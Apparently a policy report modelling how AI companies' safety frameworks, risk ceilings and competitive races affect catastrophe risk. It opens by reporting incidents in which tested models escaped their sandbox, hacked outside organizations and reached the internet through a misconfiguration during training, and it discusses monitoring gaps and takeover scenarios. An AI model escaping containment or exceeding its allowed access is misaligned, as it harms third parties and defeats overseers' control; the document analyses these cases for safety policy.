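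OpenAI had weaker safeguards for internal use of its models than for its public products. After retrospective testing, it said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company explains that it had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring this model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

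Better monitoring might have been enough. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the system with this incident in mind, so the replay is a fairly easy test.

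Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organizations, which it found by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Meta disclosed its own case on August 5 and blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access during a test that Irregular, a security startup, was running. According to KTVU, Google reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. At all four companies, the harm came from the kind of tests that frameworks rely on to find dangerous abilities. An analyst should therefore allow for some risk from testing itself, which more frequent tests could increase.

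Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all runs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code and then cleared other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

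In another incident in September, a model exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached the live internet during training. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then announced a second, broader pause, which covered other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

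These events led OpenAI to add gates on internal use. An Astra model must now pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted deployment before employees can use it widely as a coding agent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also judged that, for now, it should responsibly train frontier models without live internet access.

Anthropic acted at an even earlier stage, delaying its next model before training began. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to guard its model weights and improve alignment, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had already found and fixed over 18,000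 security issues in its own systems. No test of the new model's abilities could have triggered the delay, because the model had not been trained, so a policy model built only around thresholds cannot represent this decision.

News reports differ on whether Anthropic also stopped releasing models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes only the training delay and notes that the current models remain available. The two accounts could both be true, since a company can keep selling old models while holding back new ones. But pausing releases would be a much bigger decision than delaying training, and an analyst should mark the pause as unconfirmed.

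A simple way to include harm before release is to split the cumulative hazard in two:

H = (h_in × T_in) + (h_out × T_out),

where h_in is the monthly hazard from training, testing and internal use, h_out is the additional monthly hazard from public access, and each T is the number of months that the hazard lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h_in is 0.1 percent and h_out is 0.3 percent, and that the company uses the model internally all year. If it releases the model after one month, H for the year is 1.2 + 3.3 = 4.5 percent. If it waits until the end of the third month, H is 1.2 + 2.7 = 3.9 percent. The delay cuts the year's total hazard by about 13 percent, but an analyst who looks only at public access would calculate a cut of 18 percent. And if staff work the model harder while they wait, h_in rises and the benefit shrinks.

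### The US government's voluntary review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to share their most advanced models with the federal government as much as 30 days ahead of release. Participation is voluntary, and the stated aim is to make the models more secure. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The White House finished the framework for the reviews by the beginning of August.

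CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported around September 10 that the framework was still confidential, with no indication of when that might change. The public therefore didn't know what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

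One company, OpenAI, volunteered that it had taken part. Altman said in early September that it had submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive." On August 7, OpenAI still described government testing of Astra's capabilities as upcoming. It released the model 27 days later, so the review was probably shorter than the full 30 days.

The secrecy makes the review very hard to include in a policy model. If a company delays a model by three weeks, the government may have asked for changes, or the company may have needed the time for its own safeguards. If a model comes out on schedule, the reviewers may have approved it, or the company may never have submitted it. An analyst who assumes the review had no effect could credit the company's own framework with a delay that the government caused.

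## The view that frameworks limit risk by gating releases

The simplest way to model a framework is to assume that the company follows it. The company tests each new AI model and, if the model has crossed a threshold, withholds it until the required safeguards are in place. The framework then works as a fixed limit, and the analyst has to estimate how much of the hazard that limit removes.

### The case for a conditional limit

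METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) predicts that if developers widely adopted good RSPs, the risk of an AI catastrophe would fall significantly compared with "business as usual".

A conditional limit is attractive because it burdens a company little until danger appears. Anthropic expected the threats from AI to become very serious at some unknown point, and a company that plans to pause on a fixed date has to guess when that will be. It could give up research and revenue for almost no safety by pausing too early, or pause only after the harm has happened. A company that tests regularly and stops only when it finds danger doesn't have to guess the date.

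*Responsible Scaling Policies*, which METR published under its former name, ARC Evals, presents the same proposal and describes the goal as policies that "reliably prevent dangerous situations, but aren't unduly burdensome". *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by a supporter, calls the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling". Its author thinks calls for a general pause are too vague and sees good scaling policies as a concrete and necessary first step.

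Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next model has a one-in-five chance of crossing a threshold and that the safeguards would take six months to build. A company that pauses before every release loses six months each time. A company with a conditional limit loses 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months on average, with the same protection if its tests catch every dangerous model. If the tests miss one dangerous model in five, the average delay falls to about one month, but only because 4 percent of the company's releases are now dangerous models without the safeguards.

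The release decisions of 2025 and 2026 support the claim that gating causes little delay. Anthropic had its protections ready on the day it launched Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra by only several weeks. The claim that gating takes effect before harm occurs has less support, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and described scaling policies as a first step that safety-concerned labs could take on their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* explains that the company was adopting its policy unilaterally and wanted all frontier developers to adopt one. Both therefore claimed that frameworks would reduce the risk substantially, an effect that modelers can try to quantify.

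### A five-factor model

The formula below is an illustration of this view, with invented numbers, and doesn't come from a published paper:

H = H₀ × [1 − (1 − leakage) × Σ (share of hazard × coverage × detection × compliance × safeguard effectiveness)].

H₀ is the cumulative hazard without frameworks, and H is the hazard with them. H₀ should already reflect the precautions that companies would take anyway, for instance to keep customers or avoid lawsuits. Σ is the sum of the product in parentheses over all developers, including those without a framework, for whom the product is zero.

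The share of hazard is the fraction of the total hazard that comes from one developer's models. Coverage here is the fraction of that developer's hazard that its framework addresses.

Detection is the chance that, when a model has crossed a threshold, the company's tests show it. A precautionary rating also counts as detection, because it leads the company to add the safeguards. Compliance is the chance that the company then follows its framework, and safeguard effectiveness is the fraction of expected harm that the safeguards remove.

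These factors multiply because each depends on the one before it. Safeguards reduce harm only if the company applies them, and it applies them only if it has recognized the danger. The last factor, leakage, is the fraction of the averted harm that returns because users or rivals turn to another equally capable model.

Take three developers that account for 40, 30 and 30 percent of the hazard, with compliance rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Their average compliance, weighted by hazard, is

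(0.4 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.72.

Coverage and detection are 0.8 for all three, safeguard effectiveness is 0.7, and leakage is 0.3. The frameworks then remove

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.72 × 0.7 ≈ 0.226,

or about 23 percent of the hazard. If H₀ is 0.10, H is about 0.077, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 9.5 percent to just under 7.5 percent.

More than three-quarters of the hazard remains, even though none of these inputs looks especially bad. Perfecting one factor wouldn't change this much. The frameworks would remove 28 percent of the hazard with perfect detection, 31 percent with full compliance by all three developers, and 32 percent with either perfect safeguards or no leakage. Even if detection, compliance and safeguards were all perfect, the frameworks would remove 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8), because of gaps in coverage and leakage to other models.

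The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent of one another and of the hazard. That is doubtful, because a company in a hurry may both test less thoroughly and be more tempted to release a model anyway. Suppose that detection and compliance are both 0.95 in calm periods but fall to 0.65 and 0.49 under pressure. If the two kinds of period are equally common, the averages are still 0.80 and 0.72, as before. But suppose also that 80 percent of the hazard arises under pressure, perhaps because that is when companies release their biggest advances. Detection and compliance together then work for

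(0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95) + (0.8 × 0.65 × 0.49) ≈ 0.435

of the hazard, instead of 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576. The reduction falls from 23 to 17 percent, and the probability of a catastrophe is about 8 percent.

This loss occurs because the frameworks are weakest when most of the danger arises, not because detection and compliance are linked. If the hazard were split evenly between calm and pressured periods, the reduction would be 24 percent, slightly more than in the independent case. An analyst who measures compliance as the share of all releases that followed the rules will overstate the benefit, since most releases are probably routine.

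### Risk ceilings

In the five-factor model, a framework removes a percentage of the hazard, however large the hazard is. A stricter rule, called a risk ceiling, would limit a developer to a stated amount of hazard per month or year. The developer would have to slow down or add safeguards to stay within that limit.

The best-known recent example is *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The post discusses ways to control when AI systems above a given level of capability appear. It assumes that the US government would impose a limit on every frontier developer at once, though it allows that companies might also pace themselves voluntarily.

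The post sets out four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A second sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all of that safety research, so they would gain little by passing off research on stronger models as safety research. A third would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.

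The fourth option is a risk ceiling. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's planned work, and the company would have to keep it below a limit such as 1 percent existential risk per month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if a government can run it competently, because the others restrict only rough proxies for danger. A company could get permission to continue by choosing a safer but less efficient design. If it caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, it would have a reason to withdraw that model instead of merely slowing down.

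A ceiling of 1 percent a month is still very high. US aviation rules, according to the post, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example in which full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover over 18 months, and assessors could bring that down to about 40 percent. Three companies at 1 percent a month for 18 months would create a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or a probability of about 42 percent, which is close to the example's 40 percent. But the ceiling would also slow the companies down, and it limits the total risk only if something also limits the number of months. If the same development took 30 months, with each company at 1 percent a month, the hazard would be 0.9 and the probability about 59 percent.

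The post admits that assessors' judgments would be subjective, that companies would press assessors for favorable estimates, and that a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. It also notes that METR's existing risk report on AI companies contains no quantitative risk estimates, which a ceiling would need. Anthropic's Risk Report also lacks them.

### Why a ceiling and a deadline conflict

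*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a government could keep two promises at once: that AI development will never be too dangerous, and that it won't fall too far behind a rival's. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and his paper is a preprint. Its numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's worked example and describe a scenario rather than estimate the real risk.

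In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, so what the lab learns this month also protects every later model. The monthly hazard is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the hazard per month of having a model of a given strength in use, k is the hazard of each step to a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, because e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.5. If the lab slows down without adding to S, it takes the same steps but spends more months exposed to h. But a lab whose computing power keeps growing during an early pause can move faster through the later, more dangerous levels of model strength.

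A tight ceiling requires the lab to have a lot of safety knowledge by the time the strongest model arrives, and a deadline limits the time it has to build that knowledge. In the scenario, development starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takes 18 months at full speed. The deadline allows each milestone to arrive up to 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. The lab therefore has at most 30 months.

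Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model alone would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability.) The lab must halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling (2^5.8 ≈ 57). If it puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months.

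That is less than 30 months, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. At 57 percent of that productivity, gaining the same knowledge would take all 30 months (17.2 / 0.57 ≈ 30). Below that level, no rule can satisfy both promises. Even 57 percent may not be enough, because the calculation leaves the lab no computing power for developing the models.

Gan then constructs a plan that does leave room for development. For the first 12 months, the lab does only safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in that time. The lab can then repeat the full-speed path of development with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, and spend the rest on safety. Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Gan does not establish whether any plan would work if that figure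 is between 57 and 69 percent.

At the 69 percent level, which Gan calls the plan's productivity bound, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development at the assumed productivity. But the lab serves no customers for 30 months, so customers lose all the value of its services over two years and 13 percent over five years. The five-year loss is much smaller because the lab has far more computing power and better models in the later years.

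A government could ask for less if it had evidence that ruled out any productivity below the assumed level. The lab could then keep both promises by studying safety for the first 7.5 months and serving some customers afterward. This would reduce the five-year value by 4.1 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would again be about 8 percent.

The ceiling and the deadline alone guarantee very little. A lab that ran at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a cumulative hazard of about 1.48 and a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plan is much safer because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

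### Waiting for danger or learning early

Gan's results are evidence against waiting until danger appears to impose a limit. In his scenario, a lab developing at full speed doesn't exceed the hazard ceiling until after month 13, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Gan also simulated a lab that develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research. This plan uses the same 12 months of delay as the plan that studies safety first, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 64.5 percent, while the safety-first plan lowers it to 2 percent at the same productivity.

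Gan also compared the AI Futures Project's four options, adjusting each to use 12 months of delay, so the settings differ from those in the original proposals. In the main scenario, for example, the lab does its AI research with models from 21 months earlier instead of the nine months originally proposed. The table shows how many percentage points each option reduces the 75 percent probability of catastrophe by, and a minus sign means the option increases it.

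| Option | Main scenario | Safety research half as productive | Safety research triples in productivity as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 34.7 | 63.2 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | −6.4 | 18.9 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −20.8 | 65.0 |

The ceiling's results vary the most. If safety research is weak, the lab spends many months with dangerous models while learning very little. If stronger models make safety research much more productive, the ceiling does better than the other three options, because it puts most of the delay in the period when the lab can learn fastest.

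The AI Futures Project expects something like the second case, arguing that time is most valuable late in development, when the risk of going too fast is higher and smarter AI systems can help with safety work. Real frameworks are also less reactive than Gan's simulated ceiling. Google DeepMind's, for example, includes early-warning tests. An analyst therefore has to decide how much useful safety work a framework causes before a model crosses a threshold. The five-factor model leaves this out.

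A company could also do more safety research without delaying its models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by the same author, compares taking computing power for this research from customers with taking it from capability research. The lab starts with 5 percent of its computing power in safety. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the lab can raise that share to almost 15 percent throughout. If it uses more of the extra computing power early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a lower initial estimate. At this budget, also cutting capability research would reduce the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

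Slowing capability research delays when the lab can turn that research's computing power over to its customers. In the main scenario, customers should therefore be the ones to give up computing power if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's total once development is complete. If they couldn't, capability research should give up some as well. The answer also changes if capability research uses more than 64 percent of computing power from the start. The paper cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers.

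### How much depends on judgment

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's figures of 75 and 40 percent, which the group offered "for the sake of example". He assumes that the fall to 40 percent comes from a 12-month pause at the start, during which the lab's computing power doesn't grow and safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share. A month of ordinary safety research must then remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

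In this scenario, whether a government can keep both promises depends on an illustrative number from a blog post. If the AI Futures Project had written 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would give about 3.6 percent a month. The lab would then need to do only safety research for more than 31 months to get the final model under the same ceiling, and it would have only 30.

The 75 percent is also a judgment, and many people would put it much lower. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, of 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. When he reran the scenario with full-speed probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent, the required productivity stayed at 57 and 69 percent, because he lowered the ceiling in proportion (to 0.0018 a month for the 5 percent case) and assumed that a pause would still remove the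 same fraction of the hazard. If a government kept the original ceiling and the true danger was much smaller, the ceiling would be far easier to meet.

The safety-first plan also depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it no longer applies by the time the strongest models arrive, safety research must be about 7 percent more productive than Gan assumes for the plan to work. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the research can be slightly less productive, but customers lose 43 percent of the five-year value instead of 13 percent.

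Gan assumes that the lab follows the rule and that assessors can measure the hazard, which in the five-factor model means perfect compliance and detection. If assessors instead underestimated every hazard by half, a lab that appeared to be exactly at the ceiling would really be at twice the ceiling. At the assumed productivity, it would need another 2.9 months of nothing but safety research to bring the hazard down to the ceiling. Gan also represents the rival only by the 12-month deadline, so the rival never reacts to what the lab does.

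## The view that competition undoes voluntary limits

When a company holds back a model, it alone loses revenue, customers and perhaps its lead. But it gets only part of the benefit, because a catastrophe would hurt everyone and its own model is only one of several that could cause it. On this view, a company reconsiders its framework whenever its rivals' position changes. Compliance and leakage in the five-factor model then depend on how close the rivals are and what they release, so they are no longer fixed inputs.

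### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of this problem. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

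A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a working AI is worth 1 to the winner. The losers get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × se/μ. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

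s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, which gives a 50 percent probability of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, which raises it to 80 percent. If both teams in the two-team case chose complete safety, each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But either team could then gain by cutting safety slightly while the other stayed safe.

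A larger μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Less enmity also helps. If e falls to 0.5, teams choose complete safety in a two-team race and a safety level of 0.4 in a five-team race.

The race becomes more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, because a team with a narrow lead has to cut safety to keep it. Frameworks lead companies to publish how capable their models are, so by this reasoning even honest reporting could increase the risk.

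### More companies and less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. They also find that above a critical number of companies, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI (an AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that this happens because a company suffers from the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

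The same cutoff matters for proposals to restrict computing power. Giving each company more resources always speeds up development. But when there are few companies, they may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, concluding that even a very large shared danger doesn't deter racing. The catastrophe lowers every company's payoff, so it cancels out when a company compares deploying now with deploying later. This argument is convincing if the company thinks the danger will be the same whatever it does. If its own speed adds to the danger, the added danger doesn't cancel out, and the company has some reason to slow down.

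Some promises can still be useful under competition. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that if one company can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Extending the two-team example gives a similar result. If one team binds itself to complete safety, the other can win more easily, so it raises its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the probability of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent. Even the bound team's expected payoff rises, from 0.25 to 0.33.

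However, once the rival has become safer, the bound team could raise its payoff to 0.43 by breaking its promise and lowering its safety level to about 0.7. The benefit depends on the team being unable to take back its promise, but companies can revise a voluntary framework.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds reactive rivals to the scenario from his earlier papers. This paper is also a preprint, and its numbers describe an illustrative scenario. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. A lab that reaches the end of the scenario early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

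The central quantity is V, the value of a month: how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. A V of 1 percent means that the month takes 0.01 off H. The other symbols are:

- N, the number of labs, which is 3.
- r, the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25 percent. Labs prefer to get their money sooner.
- κ, the contest sensitivity, which is 0.075. It measures how much an early arrival helps. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
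- π, the prize's share of the total value at stake, which is 0.5. The labs keep the rest whoever wins.

If a lab is level with its two rivals and could arrive one month earlier, doing so adds V/N to the cumulative hazard, because its models account for only a third of the total hazard.

The lab gains r, or 0.25 percent, from getting its money sooner. It also raises its chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to about 35 percent (0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.017). The prize is worth one and a half times what the lab expects to end up with, so the better chance adds κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5 percent, to that expectation. The total gain is 2.75 percent.

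The lab prefers to wait only if V/N is at least as large as that gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 percent a month.

Under a common rule, all three labs arrive later together. None of them gets ahead, so the prize gives no reason to hurry, and the decision takes the whole hazard into account. The condition is then

V ≥ r = 0.25 percent a month.

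The common rule is to accept any month of delay that reduces the cumulative hazard by more than 0.0025. A racing lab's threshold is 33 times as high, so it would refuse a month that reduces the hazard by 0.08.

| Arrangement in Gan's scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of development | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
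| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row is mostly assumed. Gan keeps the 18 months and 75 percent from his earlier papers and picks κ so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. At that share, V is 8.3 percent, of which discounting and the shared hazard explain only 0.75 points. He attributes the other 7.5 to the contest. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for the prize to make labs race this fast, but not that the prize does so.

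The common rule behind the best result in the last column is also very strict. It puts 0.06 percent of computing power into capability research, which nearly stops that research, and the labs use almost all the rest to serve customers. Gan chose this share to maximize the labs' combined payoff, not to represent what the public would want. If a government allowed only 12 months of delay, for example because of a foreign rival, a common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe only to 47 percent.

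The results for two and four labs agree with the finding that more companies make the race riskier, but part of the effect depends on how Gan counts hazard. In these runs, adding a lab doesn't by itself add hazard. If each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

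### One lab's restraint

The second row of the table bears most directly on voluntary frameworks. When one lab slows to the common rule's pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

In Gan's scenario, the rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent research, rather than speeding up and cancelling out the restraint. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the probability would have been about 61 percent. The restrained lab achieves so little mainly because it controls only a third of the hazard.

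The result also depends on whether the gain is measured in cumulative hazard or in the probability of catastrophe. When danger is high, removing a given amount of hazard lowers the probability by less, because the remaining hazard is often enough to cause a catastrophe anyway. One lab's restraint achieves about 41 percent of the common rule's gain when both are measured in cumulative hazard.

When one of N labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and they speed up if it is worth less. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so rivals in that model do not react to small slowdowns. An analyst who sets leakage between labs to a positive number is therefore making an assumption about the size of the prize, and even the sign of the leakage could be wrong.

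In Gan's model, labs choose their speed, while most frameworks require safeguards and leave speed to the company. He partly accounts for this difference by raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent. The racing labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but only to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule also limits their speed. For the same reason, Gan predicts that the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, won't slow the race.

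In another test, he makes safety research 25 percent more productive. If the labs didn't change their behavior, the probability would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs speed up because development has become safer, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Someone who estimates a safeguard's benefit while holding release dates fixed would miss this effect.

### A lower level of danger

Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25 percent danger from full-speed development. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.017. That threshold is still 6.9 times as high as the one under a common rule, but the common rule now lowers the danger by 21 percentage points, from 25 to 3.8 percent, compared with 69 points in the earlier calculation.

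The main cause of racing also depends on the level of danger. Gan separates two causes: labs compete for the prize, and each lab counts only its own third of the hazard it creates. At 75 percent danger, removing the competition closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule when done first, but only 39 percent when each lab already counts the full hazard from its own research. Averaging the two results attributes 65 percent of the gap to competition. At 25 percent danger, the average is 44 percent, so the uncounted hazard is the larger cause.

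The calibration doesn't work for a danger below about 11.8 percent, because a month of delay is then worth so little that labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize. Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimates, which are lower, could still expect labs to race, but couldn't use Gan's figures for how much the contest contributes.

Gan lists four limitations of his model. First, each lab's research share stays constant, its safety effort is fixed, and revenue from customers doesn't count toward its payoff. A real lab could slow down when it sees a rival slow down, or speed up when it falls behind. Second, computing power grows at a set rate whatever the labs do, and the model leaves out foreign rivals' access to published findings. Third, safety research doesn't speed up as a lab's total computing power grows. Fourth, the inputs are illustrative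 targets, and his numerical checks don't rule out other equilibria.

The first limitation matters most for frameworks, because a company following one is supposed to change course when it finds danger, and a lab with a constant research share never changes course.

### What companies have written about their rivals

Several companies' frameworks include similar reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained an unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models until adequate safeguards were in place, but Version 3.0 removed it in February 2026.

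Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they were dangerous, so the company had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. Third, one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

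Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, which GovAI also identifies as the main argument. The policy argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected competitive pressure to make it too hard to keep.

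Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. But Anthropic had already warned in its earlier policies that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. An analyst who treated the 2023 promise as unconditional probably overstated it from the start.

Anthropic's current policy replaces the promise to pause with three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines using its threshold for automated research.

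If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay as needed. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

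None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the case that worries the theorists most. Anthropic may still choose to pause then, but doesn't promise to. A policy model should therefore treat Anthropic's duty to delay as a variable that switches on when the company has a large lead or when all relevant competitors are careful. The evidence requirement makes the switch less reliable, because Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

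OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a capability area if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

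In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's use of "marginal risk" as evidence that companies know their own safeguards work less well when others don't adopt similar ones. They note that Google DeepMind also expects its framework to protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations offer similar protection.

### The case for and against marginal risk

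Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond that of the models that already exist. Counting only this added danger is reasonable for a single decision, because safeguards prevent little harm when people can avoid them by switching to a rival's model, but they still inconvenience honest users.

Small increases in risk add up when several companies reason this way one after another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company accepts a release that raises attackers' chance of success by no more than 3 percentage points over the models already available. Four companies in turn each add 2.5 points. Each company stays within its limit, but attackers' chance of success rises by 10 points in total. Measured against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 or 2023, the second release would already have exceeded the limit.

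OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the other developer limits this drift without preventing it. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of misuse attempts and a rival's stop 50 percent, the condition alone would let OpenAI lower its rate to 51 percent. The requirement not to raise overall risk is stricter, but it depends on OpenAI's own judgment of how much harm would happen anyway. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same kind of process, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others until nobody can gain by going further.

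A modeler can represent the clause by making safeguard effectiveness depend on the comparable model on the market with the weakest safeguards. A careless release then causes harm both directly and by leading other companies to relax any of their own safeguards in response.

### Leakage to rivals and to downloadable models

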